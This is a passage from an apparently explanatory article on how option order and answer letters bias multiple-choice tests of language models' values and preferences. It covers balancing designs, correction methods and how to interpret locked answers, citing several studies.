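A tester who always listed reporting first would find U much more candid than W, and one who always listed it second would find the opposite. Balancing gives the three models the same average, but only V reports its mistakes 70% of the time in any single layout. In use, each question appears in only one layout, so the tester needs the gap between layouts as well as the average to predict the model's likely behavior.

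The larger the gap between layouts, the more the balanced average also understates a real preference. In the log-odds model, U's odds of reporting its mistakes are 9 to 1 in one layout and 1 to 1 in the other. Without the pull they would be 3 to 1, the geometric mean, so U would report its mistakes 75% of the time. A model with rates of 99% and 41% has the same 70% average as U, but would report 89% of the time without its pull.

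Measuring the gap takes more data than measuring the average. With 50 runs in each layout, the standard error is about 4 points for U's balanced preference and about 8 points for its gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out over a whole test, so Didenko and colleagues recommend reporting the *conflict rate*, the share of items on which the model chooses different content after the swap.

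### The designs and their cost

A question with two options has only two possible orders, but one with four options has 24, and each extra version requires another call to the model. The table compares the common designs.

| Design | Versions, two options | Versions, four options | What it fails to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | 2 | 2 | With four options, most pulls towards one place |
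| Rotations | 2 | 4 | Effects of the neighbouring option |
| Balanced Latin square | 2 | 4 | Effects that depend on the whole order |
| All orders | 2 | 24 | No effect of order |
| Random order | Any number | Any number | Chance imbalance |
| Letter and place crossed | 4 | 4, 16 or 576 | Chiefly effects of the options' own wording |

The first five designs usually keep the letters in alphabetical order. They cancel the combined effect of letter and position, but can't show which of the two caused it.

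Reversing the order is enough for two options but not for four, because the first and last options trade places while the middle two stay in the middle. If a model favours the first line, the two outer options each benefit half the time and the two inner ones never do. Reversal cancels a position bias only if the bias changes evenly from the top of the list to the bottom. Testers still use it for answer scales, because rotation could produce a confusing order that runs from "somewhat agree" through "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the options of 271 opinion questions and compared 50 answers from each of nine models before and after. None of the models matched the known human pattern on all five response biases in the study.

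Rotating the options puts each one in every position once. If the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the versions are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. But option 2 directly follows option 1 in three of these and never directly precedes it. If an option looks better next to a weak one, rotation does not remove that advantage.

A *Latin square* is a grid in which every option appears once in each row and once in each column. The four rotations form one. The versions 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 form a better one, because each option also comes directly after every other option exactly once. Both squares use four versions of each question. Testers can use a quarter as many prompts by showing each question only once, with a quarter of the questions in each order. Position bias then cancels out in the total score but not in the answer to any single question.

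Randomizing the order balances the positions only on average. If the tester asks model U the question ten times and tosses a coin for the order each time, the share of runs that list reporting as option A will vary around one half. That variation alone adds an error with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Using each order for five runs would avoid this error.

To separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, the tester must vary both. Four options can be put in 24 orders and given letters in 24 ways, which makes 576 combined versions. Using only four rotations of each reduces this to 16, and as few as four versions are enough if the tester chooses them carefully. In the table, the numbers stand for the contents of the options.

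| Version | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1 | B: 2 | C: 3 | D: 4 |
| 2 | C: 2 | D: 1 | A: 4 | B: 3 |
| 3 | D: 3 | C: 4 | B: 1 | A: 2 |
| 4 | B: 4 | A: 3 | D: 2 | C: 1 |

A four-option question can be tested in four versions, arranged so that each answer appears once in every position and once with every letter, and each letter appears once in every position. A model that always answers A would choose the letter A in all four versions but each position once, so the tester would see a bias towards a letter and none towards a position. Two-option questions can't be balanced this way in two versions and need all four combinations of answer order and label order. The four-version design also puts the letters out of order in three versions, which can lower accuracy.

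A test of 200 four-option questions takes 200 calls if each question is asked once. Asking each question in all four rotations of its options takes 800 calls, and asking it in all 24 orders takes 4,800. Combining every order of the options with every order of the letters takes 115,200.

In every design, the tester translates each letter back into the content it stood for, averages within each version, and then averages the versions with equal weights. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this for pairs of successive questions, crossing question order with two assignments of letters and fixing equal weights in advance. Equal weights matter when a model refuses more often in one layout. If U gave 50 valid answers with reporting as A and only 20 with reporting as B, pooling all the answers would give 79% instead of 70%.

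None of these designs cancels a preference for an option's wording, since the words move with the option. In the cultural-values test by Didenko and colleagues, the second option is on average about six characters longer than the first and contains more hedging. A model biased toward long, hedged answers would still choose those options after a swap.

That test showed its 20 models the options in a fixed order, and the counted option came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it automatically. A pilot had found no substantial order effects, but the researchers did not record how large an effect it could have detected. Most models answered every item 30 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes repeated answers almost identical. Splitting those 30 runs evenly between the two orders would have cancelled each model's position bias without adding any runs.

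Repeating a prompt reduces noise but not the error that comes from its layout. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a score's reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale up to 1. They also cite a comparison at equal cost in which GPT-4's agreement rate as a judge was 60.9% with repeated sampling alone and 62.5% when the researchers spent part of the budget on varying the order.

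### Census questions and the pull to A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of what balancing can remove. The researchers put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They read the probability of each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

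With the options in the survey's own order, the answers depended more on the model than on the question. People's answers split almost evenly on a question about a person's sex, and most people answer no when asked whether the person gave birth in the past year, but each model spread its answers about equally widely on both questions. Whatever the topic, small models put most of the probability on one option, and larger ones spread it more evenly.

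The researchers then tested every order of the options, up to 5,000 per question, or 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. They defined *A-bias* as the average probability of the letter A over all orders, minus its unbiased share, such as one half for two options. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, many of which answered A almost every time. Reversing the two options of the question about sex would have made GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

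Averaging over the orders removed almost all of the apparent opinions of the *base models*, which have had no training to follow instructions. Their answers were close to an even spread on every question, regardless of model size. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but most of these models were no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

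This result offers a simpler explanation for earlier claims about whose opinions models share. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, in the polls used, these groups' own answers were closest to an even spread, so a model that chooses at random looks most like them. They found the same pattern beyond the census, in about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and 2,300 from international ones.

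An even spread may be a sensible answer to some of the census questions, which ask about "this person" without describing anyone. An even spread after balancing can also come from a model that always picks the same letter, as Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. But neither possibility makes the original comparison between base models valid, since most of the differences between the models disappeared with the order effects.

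The researchers also varied the letter and position of each option independently in the open base models, using 3,000 random layouts per question. Label bias and position bias were both statistically significant on most questions. The bias towards A was usually stronger than the bias towards the first line, especially in small models. It persisted at all model sizes, while position bias weakened as models grew. When the researchers replaced the usual letters with others, such as R, S, N and L, label bias fell somewhat but position bias rose substantially. The order of the options therefore still needs to be balanced when the labels look neutral.

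### Balanced tests of values and preferences

Later researchers built balancing into tests of values and preferences from the start. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged similarity. They used a *full factorial* design, which tests every combination of the features under study: the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and whether the prompt asked for a justification. All four affected the answers, and the last two changed the size of the order and label biases. An order or label bias measured under one framing may therefore differ in size under another.

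Telling the models that order and labels were random did not help, and uncommon labels reduced the bias without removing it. According to Didenko and colleagues, GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only in the average over all 32 versions of the prompt. Columbia Business School (2025), which announced the results, describes the bias as a preference for the first option and recommends aggregating over several prompts. Averaging over all versions necessarily removes an overall preference for a slot, because each option occupies each slot equally often, but it doesn't show that what remains is a stable judgment.

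Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, adapted 2,182 everyday dilemmas from an existing benchmark and paired each with ten new answers modelled on the values of ten groups of cultures. They used Latin squares to put each group's answer in each of the ten positions equally often within each topic. Each of 17 models saw each dilemma once. Models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, about twice the 10% expected by chance, and every model chose it most often. Because the positions were almost perfectly balanced, a preference for one position could not have produced this result.

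The models still preferred some positions. For nine of the ten groups, they chose the answer disproportionately often when it came first. The Eastern European answer, for example, received 15.5% of its choices when listed first and 6.4% when listed eighth. Rahman and Salam call the effect negligible because their measure of it, *Cramér's V*, ranged from 0.051 to 0.088, below the common cutoff of 0.10. But with ten positions, V would be 0.10 if the first got 19% of choices and the others 9% each. Models could therefore choose the first answer almost twice as often as expected by chance, and the effect would still count as negligible. The figures also pool all 17 models, whose preferences may partly cancel out, and don't show much about any single dilemma.

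Balancing is easier for pairwise preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asks models which of two values should take priority, using all 240 ordered pairs of 16 values and five wordings, so every value comes first as often as second. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. They showed each pair in both orders and four wordings, and also used random identifiers instead of fixed labels.

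The seven open-weight models that Chawla and colleagues tested still gave circular answers. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The models produced more of these cycles than random noise around one ranking could explain, and the cycles persisted when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. They suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each internally consistent. Their statistical model often predicts new answers better than a single ranking does, but this is not direct evidence of several rankings inside the language model. Either way, a balanced rate of 70% for one pair doesn't imply that the model has an overall ranking that determines the other rates.

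### Estimating the pull and subtracting it

Some corrections avoid asking every question in several versions. The tester measures the pull once and then removes it from all the answers.

One method measures the pull toward a letter with a *content-free prompt*, in which a filler such as "N/A" replaces the question. Any preference for a letter must then come from something other than the question. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 75% on such a prompt, which is odds of 3 to 1. If it chooses to report its mistake 90% of the time when reporting is A, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 3 leaves 3 to 1, or 75%, the same as the log-odds estimate from the swap for model U. If the content-free prompt had given A only 60%, or 1.5 to 1, the corrected figure would be 86%. The correction is accurate only if the pull is the same on an empty question as on a real one.

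A position bias measured in one question format may not carry over to another. Huang and Zhang asked ten models for verdicts in three formats and balanced the order of the options in each. Order had little effect in most cases, and the assignment of letters to verdicts had none. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open answer, but towards the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points with yes and no. A correction measured in the open-answer format would have made the results of the other two worse.

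Another method estimates a *label prior*, the model's average probability for each letter, from some of the real questions. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the method as PriDe, used 5% of the questions for the estimate, then divided each answer's probability on the rest by the prior for its letter. If the tester rotates the options in that 5%, the whole test takes about 1.15 calls per four-option question instead of 4. The method's advantage over an empty prompt is that the estimate comes from questions like those it corrects. But it uses one prior for every question, so it can't correct a bias that varies between questions. Both methods also need the probabilities of the answer tokens, which, as Didenko and colleagues note, companies rarely provide for their hosted models. For those models, moving the options is often the only practical remedy.

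Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, use an estimate of a model's position bias to decide where to put the correct answer. They prompt the model thousands of times to pick one of several meaningless options, and record how often it picks each position. Then they put the correct answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to how often the model picked it. If a model picks four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer goes in those positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that ignored the question and kept picking positions at the same rates would then be right 19.2% of the time.

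With four options, spreading the correct answers evenly already gives a guessing model exactly 25%, whichever places it favours. SCOPE, which Jeong and colleagues present as a guarantee that luck can't lift a score above chance, pushes the figure below 25%. The drop differs between models, so a model that strongly favours certain places loses more on the questions it guesses than one that doesn't. The method also works only when there is a correct answer to place, which a test of goals doesn't have. Putting the power-seeking option in each model's least favoured place would replace the position bias with one that makes every model look less power-seeking.

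The SCOPE results are clearer evidence of greater consistency than of greater ability. Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 common-sense questions five times each. With SCOPE, the number of questions it answered correctly all five times rose from 337 to 398, but the number it answered with the same wrong answer every time also rose, from 34 to 59. The number it answered correctly at least three times out of five barely changed, from 419 to 417.

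### Steadier answers are not always better ones

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested whether methods that reduce the effect of order also raise accuracy. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC. For each method, they measured accuracy, the flip rate over all rotations, and the spread of accuracy across positions of the correct answer.

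The three measures often did not change together. In *two-stage prompting*, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matches the answer to one of them. On MMLU, this lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by 7.6 points from 20.3%, but its accuracy hardly changed. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its spread fell from 5.6 points to 0.8 and its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but it changed its answer on 53% of questions, almost as many as before.

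An average pull near zero is weak evidence that order doesn't affect a model's answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered MMLU questions directly, its spread was only 0.4 points, the smallest of the four models, but its choice changed with the order on 22.5% of questions. On a test of values, the corresponding result would be an average gap of about zero and a conflict rate above 20%.

A method can also remove the effect of order and still perform worse. Hanna and Feng had models write an answer without seeing the options, then used software to find the option with the most similar text. Order could not matter, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell sharply. In another method, the model scored each option separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen and Llama gave tied scores on about a fifth of the MMLU questions, so the tie-breaking rule decided the result. An option such as "all of the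 above" also makes no sense on its own. On a test of values, scoring options separately would turn a choice into a rating scale, and a tendency towards high ratings would again affect the results.

Rotation combined with reasoning had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, so balancing is compatible with good answers. But a test of goals has no accuracy score, so the tester can't use one to detect when a method has made answers steadier by making them depend less on the content of the options. A partial check is to add control items with an obvious answer, such as whether to warn a colleague about a fire, to the same procedure. If a method makes answers to these items worse, its steadier answers to the other items deserve little trust.

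## Indifference or a locked answer: how to read an even split

Suppose a tester asks a model 40 times whether it would rather have a human check its work or go without. The check is option A in half of the runs and option B in the other half. The model chooses the check 20 times, so its balanced preference is 50%. A model indifferent between the options would get this score, and so would a model that answered A all 40 times.

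The rates in each layout distinguish the two models. The torn model chooses the check about half the time in both layouts, while the model that always answers A chooses it every time in one and never in the other. This *position lock* is easy to spot but harder to interpret. If the model defaults to A because it is indifferent, 50% is a fair score. The score is misleading if a bias towards A outweighed a mild preference for being checked, or if the model never compared the options.

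### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a locked letter expresses indifference. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and averaged the results. Then they fitted a *utility model*, which assigns a value to every outcome and predicts each choice from the difference in value:

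P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome to the language model, σ is how much that value varies from answer to answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Two outcomes of equal value give 50%. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. On some pairs, a model gives the same letter in both orders. In a small sample of pairs without a confident preference, GPT-4o often kept to A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.
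2. Such order effects become rarer as models get larger, because larger models choose the same outcome in both orders more often.
3. The utility model predicts new choices much better when it is fitted to the average of both orders, which turns a locked pair into a 50–50 pair.
4. A lock gives way when the stakes change. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It always took the money when the offer was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000.
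5. Therefore a locked letter is a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference when they may answer only A or B.

The fourth premise is good evidence that GPT-4o reads the options and has preferences about money and cars, so an order effect on one pair doesn't make its preferences meaningless. But the conclusion is stronger than that, and a simple bias towards one letter would produce all four observations.

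### The same evidence under a plain pull

Suppose a model follows the log-odds formula, with a pull of s = 4 towards A, and its preference for x dollars over a car is d = 5 ln(x / 3,000). It then values the car at $3,000.

| Offer | Takes the money, as option A | Takes the money, as option B | Average | Without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 18% | 0% | 9% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
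| $3,300 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 62% |
| $5,000 | 100% | 19% | 59% | 93% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 99.8% |

This model has no strategy for expressing indifference, but its usual answers match GPT-4o's at all three prices. At $5,000, it still usually answers A in both orders, although it would take the money 93% of the time without its pull toward A. A tester who took the repeated A as a sign of indifference would be right at $3,000 but wrong at $5,000.

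The pull would also explain why the utility model fits better when the two orders are averaged. When a tester uses only one order, the answers to close pairs depend on which outcome happened to be option A, and no set of values can predict that. Averaging removes this effect whether the pull hides a preference or marks the lack of one, so the improvement shows that order affected the answers, but not why. The pull would also explain why order effects are rarer in larger models, provided that larger models have stronger preferences, because a pull of the same strength would then decide fewer pairs. Mazeika and colleagues call the strategy "learned", but they did not compare models before and after the training that might have taught it.

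The two accounts differ on pairs that are not close. A code for indifference should appear only where the model is indifferent, while a pull should affect every pair. Where the pull is too weak to change the answer, detecting it requires the probabilities behind the answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, and read the scores that open-weight models gave to each letter. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it. The models' rankings of investments stayed fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences did not, and this instability affected choices only near indifference, as expected from a pull. The models answered with a single token, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of choices or to models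 that reason before answering.

The distinction matters little for a ranking of hundreds of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimated values correlated strongly across languages, wordings and labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The distinction matters much more for a single question, such as the one about the human check, where a tester might report that the model has no preference when it does have one.

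### Locked answers in nine models

Won and colleagues measured how often an even split comes from a lock. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two options and no rule that settled the matter, and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each of nine models, 20 in each layout. They summarised the answers with a *concentration index*:

index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the balanced share of answers for one of the two options. The index is 1 if a model always chooses the same content and 0 if P is 50% for every dilemma. Testers often read a low index as a lack of firm views. Won and colleagues also counted a dilemma as locked if the model chose the same letter in most of its answers under both layouts.

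GPT-5.5 had an index of 0.95 and was locked on none of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 and answered B in 95% of runs, even though its index of 0.06 looks almost perfectly neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 had an index of 0.34 and was locked on 11. On one dilemma about fairness, it answered B in all 40 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had an index of 0.48 and was locked on nine, and the other five models were each locked on at most four.

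Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the index correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed one minus the locked share, which pushes the correlation towards −1 whatever the models are like. How firmly a model chooses on its unlocked dilemmas is more informative. Opus had an index of 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas, and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the dilemmas where the letter follows the content also tend to be those where the model has a clear view.

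An indifferent model can also look locked by chance. If each answer is a fair coin toss, A wins a majority of the 20 answers in a layout with probability 0.412, as does B, and the rest are ties. The same letter therefore wins in both layouts with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or in about six of 18 dilemmas. For DeepSeek, the same letter won in all 18, far more than expected by chance. Opus's count of 11 is also above chance (p ≈ 0.017), but Sonnet's nine is not clearly above it (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues call Sonnet undetermined.

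The majority rule counts a dilemma as locked even if the model answers A only 11 times out of 20 in each layout. A stricter rule, requiring the same letter in at least 15 of 20 answers in each layout, would help, because a model that picked letters by coin toss would meet it on fewer than one dilemma in a thousand.

### What happened when the access path changed

Won and colleagues collected these answers through the software that people typically use to reach each provider's models. They then retested the three models with the lowest indexes, calling the provider directly and enabling reasoning.

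| Model | Locked share, original client | Locked share, direct call | Locked share, reasoning enabled | Index, original client | Index, direct call | Index, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.00 | not defined | 0.22 | 0.06 | not defined | 0.63 |

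DeepSeek has no middle condition because it returns an empty answer when it has no reasoning budget. Its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63, so its apparent neutrality came from the access method rather than the model.

Reasoning accounts for only part of the change in Opus, because its index jumped between the original client and the direct call even though reasoning was off in both. The client's hidden instructions are a more likely cause of that jump. When Won and colleagues added typical agent instructions to the direct calls, Opus's balanced shares moved by 17 points on average, though not towards the profile it had shown in the client. Enabling reasoning lowered the locked share further, but Opus reasoned in only 127 of 720 runs, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas.

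Won and colleagues claim only that a locked reading is invalid, because it measures the choice of letter rather than the content of the option. They don't claim that the reasoning condition reveals a model's true values. Mazeika and colleagues could still reply that Opus was indifferent in one setting and had a preference in another, which is possible because the added instructions changed its choices. But the result shows that a tester who reports "this model is neutral" from a single access path may be describing the client rather than the model.

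Later models appear less affected, but the language and settings of the tests also differed. Claude Opus 5, answering in English, was locked on at most one dilemma at every level of reasoning effort, with an index between 0.93 and 0.96. In Korean, at maximum reasoning effort, it was locked on three. Three other Claude models tested in the same way were locked on four. Won and colleagues conclude that the lock persists, but counts of three or four could also arise without a lock if a few of the dilemmas were close.

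Some even splits come from refusals. When called directly, Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 runs, on the grounds that a single letter would distort its judgment or that the decision was not its to make. It never declined through the original client. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 26 of its 40 runs on one dilemma, and the software that read the answers picked an A or a B out of the refusal text. This made the dilemma look locked until Won and colleagues tightened the rule for reading answers.

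Locked answers can also distort comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines whether models favour their own text, reports that in one part of its data Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions less than those of other models, by about 20 percentage points. The order of the texts had decided 72% of the choices involving its own descriptions and 26% of the others, which pulled the score for its own descriptions towards 50%. On the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, the gap was only 2 points, in favour of its own descriptions. Llama was unusual, since on average across the four models compared, order decided about the same share of both kinds of pair.

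### Near a tie and far from one

Whether a pull produces a lock depends on how close the options are and how sharply a model turns a view into an answer. Huang separates these in his yes/no study by fitting a curve to each model's answers. In slightly changed notation, it reads

P = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m) / w))

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, which Huang takes from the graded ratings. The *susceptibility* m is how far the answer format shifts the point at which the model is equally likely to choose either side. It is positive when the format favours one side and negative when it favours the other. The width w, which Huang calls s, is how gradually the answers change from one side to the other, so a small w means a decisive model. In the log-odds model, d is θ/w and the pull is m/w.

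Two invented models with the same susceptibility, m = 0.2, can look very different:

| View of the dilemma, θ | Decisive model, w = 0.05 | Gap | Hesitant model, w = 0.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (torn) | 98% and 2% | 96 points | 62% and 38% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 100% and 100% | 0 points | 85% and 68% | 17 points |
| 0.9 | 100% and 100% | 0 points | 94% and 85% | 9 points |

The decisive model looks locked on close questions and unbiased on all others. The hesitant model never looks locked, but the format affects its answers on every question. A locked answer can therefore come from a decisive model on a close question.

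Huang found three different causes behind average biases near zero. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning effort seems robust, because its estimated susceptibility was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.09) even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it. Gemini 3 Flash gave firm answers on all but three dilemmas, which left little room for a bias to show. The fit suggests that it has two large biases in opposite directions, towards the word "no" and towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (a width of 0.03) that the dilemmas could hardly reveal its susceptibility. Huang adds that even for GPT-5.4-mini, the test failed to detect a bias but did not prove that there is none.

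The fit predicts averages better than single answers. Huang used it to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before reading its yes/no answers. He predicted an average word bias of −0.44 and an average position bias of −0.37, and observed −0.49 and −0.32. For individual dilemmas, the predictions correlated with the results at only 0.20 for word bias and 0.39 for position bias, and the old average would have predicted position bias better. A tester can use the fit to judge whether a small average is informative, but not whether a particular answer is locked.

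### Improving one option slightly

To tell a tie from *incomparability*, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good either, philosophers imagine making one option slightly better. This should break an exact tie, but incomparable options can remain incomparable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses this principle, under the name Small Improvements, as a premise in an argument against incomparability.

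The same experiment works on a model that answers A whether option A is $3,000 or the car. The tester raises the cash offer to $3,300 and then to $10,000, and shows each version in both orders.

| Explanation of the lock at $3,000 | At $3,300 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie, with A as the sign for "no preference" | Takes the money in both orders | Takes the money in both orders |
| Pull towards A, stronger than the preference | Still A in both orders | Takes the money in both orders |
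| Incomparable options, with A as the fallback | Still A in both orders | Probably takes the money in both orders |
| The model ignores the contents | Still A in both orders | Still A in both orders |

GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 rule out only the last explanation. Mazeika and colleagues changed the price by a factor of about three each time, which is too coarse to test for an exact tie. Since more money is better, the car can't be exactly as good as both $3,000 and $3,300. If GPT-4o had still answered A in both orders at $3,300, its answers could not have marked an exact tie at both prices. They could have marked a rough tie, but then indifference and the pull would predict the same answers.

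Testing intermediate prices would also show the range over which the answer is locked. The invented model with s = 4 usually answers A in both orders from about $1,350 to $6,700. Its true point of indifference, $3,000, is the geometric mean of those two prices, so the tester can recover the preference that the lock hides if the pull toward A is equally strong at every price.

A pull and incomparability are harder to tell apart, because a small improvement shouldn't change the chosen letter in either case. But a pull should still let the probabilities move a little. In the invented model, the chance of taking the money when it is option B rises from 1.8% to 2.9% as the offer rises to $3,300. Detecting this from written answers would take about 3,000 runs at each price, but it is much easier if the tester can read the token probabilities. Letting the model answer in its own words may also help,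 since a model with a mild preference should name the option it prefers, while an indifferent one can say that it doesn't mind.

Slight improvements are less obvious for values and goals. The tester might make the human check faster, or have it catch one more error a month. As a control, the tester can offer the faster check against the slower one, in both orders. A model that locks on this pair does not respond to the difference, so its lock on the original question can't be interpreted by this method. Most models should pass when one option is plainly better, since the models in Buchanan and Foster's study almost never chose an investment that was worse in every respect.

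### What to report beside the score

A report that gives a balanced score near 50% also needs to give the rate in each layout for every question. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked questions alongside any index of how firmly a model chooses, and comparing that share with the one expected by chance. The chance share is 0.339 with 20 answers per layout, but 0.5 with any odd number, because ties are then impossible. If the share of locked questions is well above chance, they recommend also reporting the index for the questions that are not locked, labelled as a result for those questions only.

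For the locked questions, the tester should report the results of at least one small and one large improvement, with each version asked in both orders. The tester should count refusals separately and keep the raw text so that others can check how the software read it. The report should also name the client, any instructions the tester knows the client added, the reasoning setting and how often the model reasoned. Without the last figure, a reader of Opus's results would assume that the model had reasoned about all 18 dilemmas, when it had reasoned about only nine.
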